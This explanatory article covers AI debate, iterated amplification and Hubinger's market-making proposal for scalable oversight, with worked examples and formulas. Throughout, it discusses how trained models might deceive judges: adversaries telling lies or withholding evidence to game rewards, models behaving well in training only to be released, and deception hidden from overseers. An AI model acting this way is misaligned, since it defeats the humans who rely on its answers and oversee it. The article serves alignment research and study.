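# Market making and debate judged by amplified humans: two ways to combine debate with amplification

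## Debate, amplification and why they have been combined

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems to answer questions when their trainers cannot check the answers. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a person decides who won. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of copies of the model, and the model learns to give the same answers as that person.

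In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed two ways of combining debate with amplification. One keeps the debate but gives the people involved the help that amplification provides. The other, market making, trains a model to forecast what a person will eventually think while a second model argues against the forecast. Debate has been tested far more than the other techniques. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed amplification and market making among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

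### Answers that people cannot check

Training a model requires some way of scoring what it does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph, but some tasks can't be scored in either way. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Nobody can reliably judge a proposed policy by looking at it. Waiting for the results is possible in principle but far too slow for training, since data on how a new public transit system turned out would take about ten years to arrive.

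Developers in this position usually settle for a measurable proxy that tends to correlate with what they want, such as user satisfaction. This becomes a problem when a capable model maximises the proxy, because the model can also raise its score by merely appearing to do what developers want or by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same difficulty by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. A person cannot perform some harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. For still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but its criticism may be wrong in some equally subtle way, and so may the reply to the criticism.

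This problem is usually called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines it as the question of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. The problem already arises in practice. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, developers who train models for creative writing or experimental design still depend largely on expert labels and on ratings from other language models. Rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning rather than only withholding a reward.

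Below, H is the human judge whose verdict provides the training signal, and M is the model being trained. In many experiments, a language model stands in for the human.

### Debate

In a basic debate, two copies of M receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. H reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both may defend the same answer if they predict it will win. After training, users need only the opening answer.

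Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first copy, proposes Alaska. Bob, the second, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and H leans towards Bali. Alice replies that H's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change H's mind. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska.

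Debate is attractive because H has to read very little. A full case for any destination would branch into beaches, seasons, prices, visas and the replies to each point, but a debate follows only one path through that tree. If the debaters are good, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so an answer that survives the debate has probably been tested where it was weakest. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game to the end and counting the score.

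All of this depends on how the debaters play, so the argument for debate is about equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an opponent can expose an opening falsehood in terms H understands, so a debater does better by opening with the truth. Honesty on both sides would then be the equilibrium, and training by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, would push M towards it.

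Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. They also concede that they know of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges. For example, training could cycle if both copies became honest and, with no lies to catch, got worse at catching them, so that one copy could start lying again and win for a while.

Their own experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images if the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not. The result supports the idea that a weak judge can benefit when opposing players choose the evidence,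 and it shows that the outcome depends heavily on the rules. It is limited evidence about human judges, who bring their own opinions to a debate.

### Amplification and HCH

Amplification starts from the observation that a human, H, could answer harder questions with better help. Amp(H, M) denotes H answering a question with help from copies of a model M, which H can ask sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues use slightly different notation. In imitative amplification, the version that matters here, M learns by supervised learning to reproduce the answers of Amp(H, M).

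To answer the holiday question, H asks one copy of M which destinations have the right climate in February, another what the flights cost, and a third whether the passport will be ready. H then weighs the replies and names a destination. That answer becomes a training example, and M learns to produce it directly from the original question.

At first M answers at random, so Amp(H, M) is just H working alone. M learns from H's answers to handle the simple questions that H can answer unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for M, M learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. Each new model M₍ₖ₊₁₎ imitates Amp(H, Mₖ). The first useful model imitates a person, the next imitates a person who can consult imitations of a person, and so on, forming a tree that gains a level each round. The improvement comes from better assistants, while H's own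 ability stays the same.

If the process reaches a point where further rounds change nothing, M gives the same answers as Amp(H, M). Paul Christiano calls that fixed point HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree of humans who can each pass sub-questions to others like themselves. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, used the example of planning a holiday in an interview with Filan (2021). One copy of you looks up flights, another climates and another travel restrictions, and any of them can delegate further.

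No real system reaches HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) points out that exact convergence would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) gives the example of an infinitely deep HCH that could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, a search that no trained model could compress into a quick answer. HCH is useful mainly as a description of what the training aims at. Because it consists entirely of people, one can at least reason about whether its answers would be trustworthy.

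Amplification's main assumption is that H can coordinate several copies of M to do better than one copy would alone. Even if ten copies together do only slightly better than one, M still has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial problems, including finding the shortest route through a network. M learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples of solutions. But a hand-written program split all five problems into parts, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up the questions that matter to them.

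### What each method lacks

Debate and amplification are closely related. Irving and colleagues report that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", and they devote a section of their paper to what they call an approximate equivalence between the two. Both methods work through a tree of questions too large for anyone to read. In amplification, one role finds the sub-questions, a second answers them, and a third assembles the result. The second role corresponds to a debater and the third to the judge. The methods differ in the first role, which amplification gives to a human, or a model trained to copy one, while debate gives it to an opponent with a strong incentive to pick a sub-question that damages the other debater's case.

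The first weakness of amplification is that H may be unable to find a good way of splitting a question even when one exists. Harth treats this as a motivation for debate. A large number of options can also cause difficulty by itself. Suppose H can compare holiday destinations only two at a time and there are 1,024 of them. Amplification needs ten levels of questions, because each level halves the field. A debate needs only two statements, because a debater who proposes a suboptimal destination loses as soon as the other names a better one.

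A poor split can also leave out the point of the question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study in which delegating sub-tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-tasks identified what a conversation was about, but none covered whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

The second weakness is that M learns only by imitation, so training never rewards it for an argument that the assisted human would not have produced. Hubinger also doubts whether imitation provides a rich enough signal to learn every kind of task efficiently, although he expects it to do well on mainly intellectual work.

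Debate makes up for much of this but has problems of its own. Training pushes M to win, and nobody can describe in advance what perfect play in front of a human judge looks like. Debate has no counterpart to HCH that one could inspect part by part. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether honest and helpful play would dominate. Some positions may be easier to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, for instance because they have fewer parts to attack.

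Debate also depends on an unaided judge who hears two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked lay people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, partly because the experiment deliberately included many judges who began with mistaken beliefs. More than two in five verdicts were still wrong after the debate, and each would have rewarded the wrong debater.

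The results of Elasky and colleagues, who used weaker language models as judges, support the same conclusion. A critic improved the verdicts only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking its word for them. They tested only five pairs of models, so this is more a hypothesis than a law. If it holds, the judge's ability to check claims matters a good deal.

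### Two ways of combining them

Irving and colleagues suggested bringing debate and amplification closer together by training amplification's questioner as an adversary that looks for inconsistencies in the answers, or by training debaters partly on statements supplied by humans. Hubinger turned the general idea of combining the methods into two specific designs.

The first method appeared in February 2020 in Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. Copies of M help the human judge the debate, and in Hubinger's original version Amp(H, M) also produces the arguments. Each debate yields two training signals: a reward for winning, and a measure of how far M's own output differs from that of the assisted human. One reason for using both, which Rohin Shah gave in a discussion of the post with Hubinger, is that a model that cannot imitate perfectly must make some errors, and imitation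 alone does not necessarily steer it towards harmless ones. For example, imitation training may penalize a wrong passport date no more than an odd turn of phrase. The reward for winning can penalize the wrong date more heavily, and it encourages arguments that no human would have thought of. Developers can shift the weight between the signals to move the training towards pure debate or towards pure amplification, whose limit is HCH.

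The second design followed in June 2020, in Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*. It replaces the two matched debaters with a predictor, M, which forecasts H's final answer, and an adversary, Adv, which is rewarded for finding arguments that change the forecast. M's target is the answer H would hold once no further argument changed it. Like debate, the design uses an adversary to search for whatever the current answer overlooks. Like imitative amplification, it trains a model to match a human's answers rather than to win. Hubinger sees the most significant advantage over debate as per-step myopia: M and Adv can each work by optimizing only for the current step's reward, whereas a debater has to plan for the whole debate. Hubinger expects this narrower objective to be easier to verify, and a model that has it should have no incentive to deceive its trainers now for a later gain. A further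 argument is that two debaters can present H with at most two answers, even when a question has many, whereas an adversary free to argue for any answer should, in the limit, force M to take account of every one that H might find convincing.

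## Market making: predicting where a judge's opinion will settle

In market making with a yes-or-no question, M outputs one number, the probability that H will answer yes after hearing Adv's arguments. After training, developers keep only M, which should predict H's settled judgment without anyone going through the arguments again.

### The training procedure

In *AI safety via market making*, a training run on a single question goes like this:

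1. M reads the question and any arguments made so far, together called Qₜ, and gives a forecast pₜ.
2. Adv reads the same text, may put questions of its own to M, and writes an argument xₜ.
3. The argument joins the text, so Qₜ₊₁ consists of Qₜ and xₜ, and M forecasts again.
4. The cycle repeats until the forecast stops moving or the run reaches a set number of rounds.
5. H reads the question with all the arguments and gives a final probability, v.

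M's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, compares each forecast with H's final verdict:

M's loss at step t = −v log pₜ − (1 − v) log(1 − pₜ)

This is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for forecasts, and it is smallest when pₜ equals v. Adv's loss is the size of the change in the forecast, with a minus sign so that larger changes count as better:

Adv's loss at step t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

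The direction of the change doesn't matter. M makes no forecast after the last argument, so Hubinger suggests scoring that argument by either using H's verdict v as the next value or running M once more.

Suppose the question is whether H should choose Bali over Alaska, and a partly trained M starts with a forecast of 0.30. Adv argues that Bali is warm in February, and the forecast rises to 0.70. Adv then argues that H's passport will not arrive in time, and the forecast falls to 0.55. Adv's last argument is that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. H reads all three arguments and settles on 0.60.

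| M's forecast | M's loss | Adv's next argument | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.865 | Bali is warm in February | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | The passport will not arrive in time | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.678 | An expedited passport takes two weeks | 0.05 |

With natural logarithms, the first loss is 0.6 × 1.204 + 0.4 × 0.357, or 0.865. Because H's verdict is uncertain, the lowest possible loss is 0.673, which M would get by forecasting exactly 0.60. The three forecasts exceed that minimum by 0.192, 0.023 and 0.005. Training therefore pushes M mostly to improve its opening forecast, which is the one that matters after training, when M has no arguments from Adv to read.

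H has to judge only once per run, and all of M's forecasts are scored against that verdict. Adv's reward can be computed without a human, except perhaps at the last step. This saves H's time, but it also means that Adv mostly learns to change M's estimate of H's opinion, which can differ from changing H's opinion.

The loss also determines what M should predict when it cannot tell which arguments are coming. If H ends at 0.80 in half of the runs that begin the same way and at 0.40 in the other half, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the mean, 0.60. A well-trained M therefore accounts for arguments before Adv makes them, and Adv gets no reward for an argument that M has already accounted for. If M had opened at 0.60 in the example and stayed there, Adv would have gotten no reward for any of the three arguments.

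Developers discard Adv because the arguments that earn it a reward change every time M improves. By the end of training, it may be searching for any odd remark that still changes M's prediction. Hubinger expects Adv to be of little use in the limit. M's target is steadier because M is always trained to predict H's final verdict.

An implementation also needs a rule for when the forecast has settled. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) prompted one language model to play both roles, with no training, and ended a run once the last three forecasts were within 0.2 of each other or after ten judgments. Under that rule, the Bali run would continue after forecasts of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.55, and would stop if M's fourth forecast were 0.60. The researchers left open how well the procedure withstands deceptive arguments.

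### The market analogy

Hubinger arrived at the design by thinking about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some proposition turns out to be true. The price of a contract can be read as a probability. If a share of "yes" costs 30 cents, a share of "no" costs 70. M corresponds to the market maker, who always quotes a price and trades at it, and Adv corresponds to a trader.

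This trader, however, can change the probability of the event it is betting on. Suppose an action would change the probability from p, the current price, to q, and the trader's budget B is too small to move the price. If q is higher than p, the trader buys "yes" and can expect to get back B × q/p. If q is lower, the trader buys "no" and can expect to get back B × (1 − q)/(1 − p). In either case, the expected profit grows as q moves further from p, so the trader looks for an action that makes the current price badly wrong.

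For example, a trader who spends $100 at a price of 0.30 and then raises the probability to 0.70 gets back $233 on average. The trader's profit only approximately matches Adv's reward, which is the absolute change in probability. Raising the probability to 0.55 would bring the trader a profit of $83, while lowering it to 0.02 would bring $40, but Adv would choose the second because the change is larger. This difference affects which argument comes first but not where the process ends, because both the trader and Adv stop gaining when no available action moves the probability away from the price.

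Suppose the price holds steady with such traders present. If some action could still shift the probability, a trader would take it and profit. The price must therefore already reflect every profitable action, including those nobody has taken. Hubinger replaces the proposition with H's opinion and the actions with arguments. The stable price is then an estimate of what H would think after hearing every available argument, which is H's settled judgment.

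Strictly, the reasoning covers only one action at a time. Hubinger says that if a run continues until the forecast converges, no further single argument should change the forecast much. Adv could still leave out two arguments that are decisive together but have no effect separately, because neither would earn it anything on its own turn. To earn a reward for them, Adv would have to fit both into one argument.

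People who design real markets treat a trader's power to affect the result as a fault. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, point out that traders in a traditional prediction market cannot affect how it resolves. They propose a market for questions that no future event will answer, such as which of two language models is better at a task. In this market, the evidence that traders submit can decide the result. A trader may then gain by submitting only some of the evidence, which makes the collection unrepresentative. Part of their remedy is to have the market wait for a fixed number of pieces of evidence, so that a trader who contributes a few can shift the likely result only slightly.

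Market making cannot use that remedy, because a single argument may reverse H's opinion and Adv's reward encourages it to look for such arguments. Instead, market making gives Adv another turn, in which Adv can earn reward by supplying whatever it left out before.

There is also a precedent for using a later opinion in place of the truth. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) pays most forecasters according to how much closer their forecast is to the final one than the previous forecast was, measured by cross-entropy. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and so knows more. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium if, among other things, forecasters are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and hold pieces of information that are independent once the true answer is fixed.

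M's loss has the same form, with H as the well-informed last reader. But people don't reason ideally, and everything H reads in market making comes from one source that selected it for its effect. The loss still rewards M for forecasting H accurately, but the theorem does not settle whether H's final opinion is a good substitute for the truth.

### Questions with many possible answers

A model that answers only yes or no, without explanation, is of limited use, especially since it will sometimes be wrong. For open-ended questions, M instead assigns a probability to every text that H might write as a final answer. Ordinary language models can already do this by assigning probabilities to a text piece by piece. The run ends when H writes an answer, A. M's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave A at that step.

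Adv still earns a reward for changing the forecast, but measuring the change now takes a comparison of two whole distributions. Hubinger uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old forecast would have done at predicting the new one:

KL(new ‖ old) = the sum, over all answers a, of new(a) × log[new(a) / old(a)]

Suppose M gives Alaska a probability of 0.5, Bali 0.4 and Hawaii 0.1. An argument that moves 0.3 from Alaska to Bali earns Adv 0.208, while one that moves the same amount from Alaska to Hawaii earns 0.371. Adv therefore earns more by raising the probability of an answer that M considered unlikely, which suits a design meant to cover every position. A drawback is that Adv can also earn some reward by changing only how H words the same answer, because the distribution is over texts.

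After training, a user can sample answers from M as from any language model. Ideally, these answers would be samples of what H would say after hearing every argument.

### Cross-examining the adversary

Nothing described so far stops Adv from lying. To address this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination, in which one party questions a copy of another saved at the time it made a claim. The idea comes from research on debate at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The saved copy has no access to later objections, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them.

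In market making, every argument comes with a saved copy of Adv that later versions of Adv can question. They can also use transparency tools to work out what the copy is computing. Suppose the forecast for Bali is 0.30 and Adv falsely claims that every hotel in Alaska has closed. M's forecast rises to 0.70. On the next turn, Adv questions the saved copy, finds a contradiction and adds it to the text. H should then disregard the claim, and the forecast returns to 0.30.

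Adv earns 0.40 for telling the lie and another 0.40 for exposing it. Its reward is an absolute value and cannot be negative, so Adv is never penalized, whereas a debater caught lying can lose the debate. Adv is instead deterred from lying because M stops reacting to such lies as it learns that H ends up ignoring them. If Adv exposes them nine times in ten, M's best forecast after hearing one is 0.34, and the lie earns 0.04.

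Even after that large reduction, a lie with a one-in-ten chance of surviving may be the best move available, because a true argument already reflected in M's prediction brings no reward. The reward for exposing a lie also shrinks as M learns to predict the exposure. Cross-examination can therefore remove the incentive only for lies that Adv reliably exposes. Hubinger hopes, but doesn't claim to have shown, that this will include all lies.

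### The predictor as overseer

Cross-examination does nothing to keep M honest, and M is the model that people will use. The design therefore adds oversight by an amplified human, Amp(H, M), which is H with help from M. Amp(H, M) estimates the probability that M is optimizing for something beyond its loss on the current step, and training adds that probability to M's loss. Amp(H, M) makes the same estimate for Adv, whose loss also rises with it.

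The check concerns per-step myopia because both models would benefit from looking ahead. M's forecast influences which argument Adv makes next, so a forward-looking M could choose forecasts that steer the discussion toward an outcome that is easy to predict. A forward-looking Adv could reveal its information gradually. If the two parts of M's loss had equal weight, an estimated probability of 0.2 would add about as much to M's loss as its poor opening forecast did in the Bali example.

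The overseer should improve along with M, since a better predictor of H's settled judgment makes a better assistant. This requires training M on many questions about oversight. An obvious weakness is that M helps to judge itself.

Hubinger discusses a similar check in the overview of 11 proposals and stresses that it must catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the signs. Even an overseer stronger than the model might then miss them. Market making also requires developers to keep two models behaving as intended, while debate and amplification each train only one. Hubinger accepts that developers could add an overseer to debate as well, so the overseer by itself gives market making no lasting advantage over debate.

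### Does the judge hear every argument?

Adv can argue for any position, while a debate presents only two. Of market making's advantages over debate, this one most directly affects the quality of the answers. Hubinger thought it probably made market making better than debate, but said in reply to a comment that he did not believe this very strongly.

Two-sided debate takes more answers into account than Hubinger's comparison suggests. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, the second debater can search all possible answers for one that beats the first, so if Alaska wins against a good opponent, it has been tested against the strongest single alternative. Hubinger's comparison better fits the version of debate in the overview of 11 proposals, where the second debater must defend the second most probable answer.

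Market making is more useful when H's view of two options depends on a third. For instance, learning that Hawaii is warm and requires no passport may change how much H minds needing a passport for Bali. In a debate between Alaska and Bali, H will hear about Hawaii only if it helps one of the debaters, whereas in market making Adv can mention it whenever doing so would change the forecast.

Rohin Shah, commenting on Hubinger's post, objected that market making is harder for the judge than debate, because H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments instead of only recognising which of two arguments is better.

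Shah's example was adding up a long list of numbers, say 1,024, when H can check only the sum of two numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half, and the other side disputes a half whose sum is wrong. After ten such steps, the dispute is about a single number, which H can check. H can accept the parts that nobody disputed, because the opponent had an incentive to dispute any false one. H has no similar reason to trust Adv's statement about half of the list, so Adv has to take H through about a thousand additions. Hubinger's answer was to let Adv cite M's own answers to smaller questions, which works only if H can trust those answers.

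Market making also depends on H continuing to consider new arguments. Another commenter, Ofer, imagined an opening argument so manipulative that H adopts an extreme opinion and ignores everything that follows. Adv would earn a large reward, and the forecast would then stop changing, just as it would if H had heard every argument and settled on a judgment. Ofer noted that debate faces the same danger.

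The order of the arguments should make no difference either. Hossain and colleagues require this of their market, where the result depends on how many pieces of evidence support each answer. But a person may give more weight to the first or last argument. H's opinion after all the arguments would then depend on their order, and M would learn to predict the opinion that follows from Adv's usual order.

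Even a patient judge who is unaffected by the order of arguments may find some falsehoods more convincing than any correction. Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this problem with debate. If the false arguments still won after the judge had heard every argument, M would learn to give the false answer.

Adv must be able to find the arguments and have a reason to make them. In Hubinger's informal description, Adv tries to change what H will think, but the formal reward measures the change in M's next forecast. Suppose M wrongly believes that H does not mind long flights. An argument about the flight to Bali will not move the forecast, so Adv has no reason to make it. H never hears the argument, and the final verdict does not correct M's mistake. Scoring the last argument against H's actual verdict would help, because Adv could then earn reward from M's mistakes, but only on one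 turn in each run. Adv might also find the argument by chance while exploring during training.

H may also see an argument without the context that would correct it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), which generalises market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. One fact raises a buyer's estimate to 40%, and a second brings it back down to 20%. A seller who knows both facts, and whose pay depends on how useful the information looks immediately, earns most by revealing only the first. In market making, Adv would at first do the same, because the first fact alone moves a naive forecast by 0.30 and the two together move it by only 0.10. On the next turn, however, revealing the second fact would move the forecast by 0.20, so Adv has a reason to reveal it, provided the run does not stop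 too soon.

The problem in their second example is harder to fix. A true argument favours the better of two options, but an easy rebuttal defeats it. A sound reply to the rebuttal exists but takes a great deal of effort to provide. In their mechanism, which judges each contribution at the end, nobody offers the true argument because defending it would take too much effort.

Hubinger's version does not penalize Adv for making arguments, but H's reading time and the amount of text M can take in still limit them. Adv would make the argument and then the rebuttal, since each moves M's forecast. If the rebuttal were too long to fit, H would end up choosing the worse option, and M would learn to predict that choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from such an error cannot exceed the effort of defending the right answer, but have not yet done so.

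## Whether the predictions settle, and on what

Market making is meant to make M's forecast match H's settled judgment. This requires the forecast to stop changing within a run, and it requires M and Adv to reach strategies during training that neither would gain by changing. Even then, the forecast may be false, so proving that training converges would not show that M's answers are right. Convergence still matters, because without it even a judge who always reached the truth in the end would be of little use.

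### Per-step and per-episode myopia

An episode is one complete run of a training procedure, such as a whole debate or all the forecasts on one question. An agent with per-episode myopia plans freely within an episode but ignores later ones, while an agent with per-step myopia cares only about the reward for its current move.

Debaters must plan for the whole debate, so they cannot have per-step myopia, but they still need per-episode myopia. According to *AI safety via market making*, a debater that cared about later episodes might behave well in training only so that developers release it, and then stop behaving well. Imitative amplification also needs myopia, because a model that looked ahead could shape its answers to make the human consulting it easier to predict.

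Hubinger expects per-episode myopia to be very difficult to enforce. Once a model plans several moves ahead, an inspector must check whether the planning stops at the end of the episode. With per-step myopia, the inspector only has to check whether the model plans across moves at all, which Hubinger thinks is considerably easier.

This argument is more convincing for M than for Adv. M's forecast on a yes-or-no question is a single number, so M has little legitimate use for a plan. Adv writes a whole argument in one move and may first question M and saved copies of itself. An inspector would find plenty of planning even in a well-behaved Adv and would have to check that none of it extended beyond the current move, much as with debaters. The advantage is also only over debate, since Hubinger notes that an overseer could check for per-step myopia in most forms of amplification too.

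Gho and colleagues use "myopic" in a different sense from Hubinger, whose Adv reads every earlier argument and ignores only future rewards. Their myopic agents are "blind to past information". They say this prevents long-term scheming, but forgetting the past would not stop a model from planning ahead.

### Selling the truth in small pieces

Market making resembles an older scheme that Katja Grace described in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a seller who has a lot of evidence. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but does not trust the seller to show all of it. The seller could probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace proposes paying the seller every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period.

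Suppose the buyer leans towards Alaska and pays the seller $10 for each change of mind. Bali's warm weather changes the buyer's mind, the passport problem changes it back, and the expedited passport changes it again, so the seller earns $30. If the full evidence favours Bali, a seller who stopped after the passport problem would miss out on the last $10. Whenever the buyer holds the wrong view, revealing the missing evidence would earn the seller another $10, so the seller's most profitable strategy must end with the buyer holding the right view. The seller may still withhold evidence that would make no difference to the buyer's view.

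The buyer could cheat by listening to everything and never admitting to a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to acting or betting on whatever view stands when the period ends. Market making avoids the problem because a program calculates Adv's reward from M's forecasts.

Hubinger noticed the similarity while developing market making. Paul Christiano had already examined Grace's scheme and eventually decided it was untenable, because a far-sighted seller makes the most money by splitting the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces. If a buyer is nearly undecided and the seller has ten facts for each destination, presenting all the facts for Bali and then all those for Alaska changes the buyer's mind at most twice, while alternating between them could change it twenty times.

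Adv's reward depends on how far the forecast moves, and splitting the evidence can increase that too. Suppose M starts at 0.50 and Adv has evidence that will settle the question. If Adv presents it all at once, the forecast goes to 0 or 1 and Adv earns 0.50. Adv could instead present enough to move the forecast to 0.75 or 0.25, earning 0.25, and keep the rest for the next turn. From 0.75, a well-calibrated forecast rises to 1 three times in four and falls to 0 once in four, so Adv earns another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. With smaller pieces, the forecast moves back and forth more before reaching 0 or 1, and Adv earns more.

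An Adv with per-step myopia would take the 0.50 immediately, since the alternative offers only 0.25 on that move. Hubinger therefore calls the need for a myopic trader "more of a feature than a bug". Almost any training method will need some kind of myopia, and Hubinger expects this kind to be easier to enforce.

The choice of reward also matters. For open-ended questions, Adv earns the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive forecasts. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the average total reward is the same however Adv divides the evidence. In the example, it is 0.693 with either one argument or two. Adv would therefore gain nothing on average by waiting, but it might still exploit M if M's forecasts were badly calibrated, as they are bound to be early in training.

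### One hundred coins

Rohin Shah argued in the comments on the post that Adv might keep the forecast from settling even if it cared only about the present step. In his example, the question is how many of 100 flipped coins came up heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but H can look at only one at a time. H's answer is the number of known heads plus half the number of unseen coins, which is a sensible estimate if Adv picks coins at random. H therefore starts at 50. Each head Adv reveals raises the answer by 0.5, and each tail lowers it by 0.5.

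Suppose 60 of the coins are heads and a run allows ten arguments. H's final answer must fall between 45 and 55, so it cannot reach the correct answer, 60. If Adv reveals coins at random, H will on average see six heads and answer 51. M's best opening forecast is therefore 51, even though M can see that the correct answer is 60. The first coin raises M's forecast by 0.36 if it is heads and lowers it by 0.55 if it is tails, and Adv can expect to earn about 4.6 over the run. With a very large number of coins, half of them heads, the size of each move approaches 0.5.

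So far, the only problem is that H runs out of time. If H has time to see every coin and Adv always reveals all 100, H always ends at 60. M then learns to forecast 60 from the start, and no argument moves the forecast. Market making is supposed to produce this result, and Adv gets no reward for it.

Shah suggested that Adv would do better by being unpredictable. Suppose Adv has 100 turns, and on each turn it reveals a random coin with probability one half and otherwise reveals nothing. H will see about 50 coins and end at 55 on average, so M's first forecast is 55. On the first turn, a head raises the forecast by 0.25 and a tail lowers it by 0.25. Silence lowers it by 0.05, because Adv has one fewer turn to reveal the surplus of heads. Adv can expect to earn 0.15 on that turn, compared with nothing when it reveals everything, and M's forecast does not settle at 60.

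Hubinger replied that an Adv that reasoned like this would not be myopic in the intended sense. In the example, once M has learned its forecasts, revealing a coin earns 0.25 and silence earns 0.05, so an Adv that takes M as given will reveal a coin every time. Silence is worthwhile only because M has learned to expect it. To choose silence, Adv would have to consider how its general policy had influenced M's training. Hubinger wants Adv to consider only what its present argument causes, as causal decision theory recommends. This restriction also matters outside market making, because a model that considered these indirect effects could deceive its trainers even if it cared only about the present step.

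Shah asked how to train such a model. Hubinger proposed starting with a policy gradient method, which makes an argument more likely if it earned a high reward, and counting only the reward for the current step. This gives Adv no incentive to optimize beyond that step, but it doesn't guarantee that Adv won't. Hubinger would therefore add oversight and cross-examination, but he said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

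Shah thought the design fails here, guessing that even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration, training would not lead M to report the true number of heads. Shah thought one could prove that self-play reaches an equilibrium in debate, which is a zero-sum game, and expected a similar proof that imitative amplification reaches the truth about the coins. Shah was more optimistic about debate than Irving and colleagues, who knew of no theory that guaranteed convergence in practice.

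Market making is harder to analyse because it does not fit the standard models. In an ordinary two-player game, Adv would consider how its arguments affect its later rewards. Here it is supposed to ignore that effect, even though each argument changes the text Adv is given on its next turn.

The figures for the coins partly support Hubinger. Training on the present step's reward would push an Adv that is silent half the time towards revealing more. But once M always forecasts 60, all of Adv's moves earn zero, so the reward no longer encourages it to reveal coins. If Adv gradually stopped revealing them, H would end nearer 50, M would learn to forecast that, and revealing coins would earn a reward again. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Developers could also undo the effect of a myopic reward if they trained several pairs of M and Adv and kept the Adv with the highest total reward,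 because this would favour one that had stayed unpredictable.

Shah acknowledged that H could also prevent the problem by judging differently, but doubted whether H could find a suitable strategy for every question people might want to ask.

### When only a mixture is stable

The coin example allows only one kind of argument. Shah thought that with a free choice of arguments, there might be no stable pair of fixed strategies, and the players might have to randomise (a mixed equilibrium). This happens if, for every answer H could give, including the true one, Adv can say something that would change H's answer.

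Shah's example was a list of 100 numbers that sum to about 1,000. Adv says that it picked two of them at random, got 20 and 30, and so expects a total of 25 × 100, or 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest numbers. If this false claim affects H's answer even slightly, Adv has a reason to make it.

Hubinger replied that a misleading argument stops earning reward if another argument can undo its effect, because M learns that H will return to the original answer. He thought such an argument probably existed, and that cross-examination might expose the false claim about picking at random. Shah answered that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit into the text that H reads.

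Suppose there is room for just one more argument. Adv can present the false sample, after which H will answer 2,500, or the correct calculation, after which H will answer 1,000. Adv gets more reward from the false sample if M expects 1,000, and from the correct calculation if M expects 2,500. The only stable arrangement is for Adv to use each argument half the time and for M to give each answer a probability of one half. Causal myopia does not prevent this, because every switch increases the reward on the present step.

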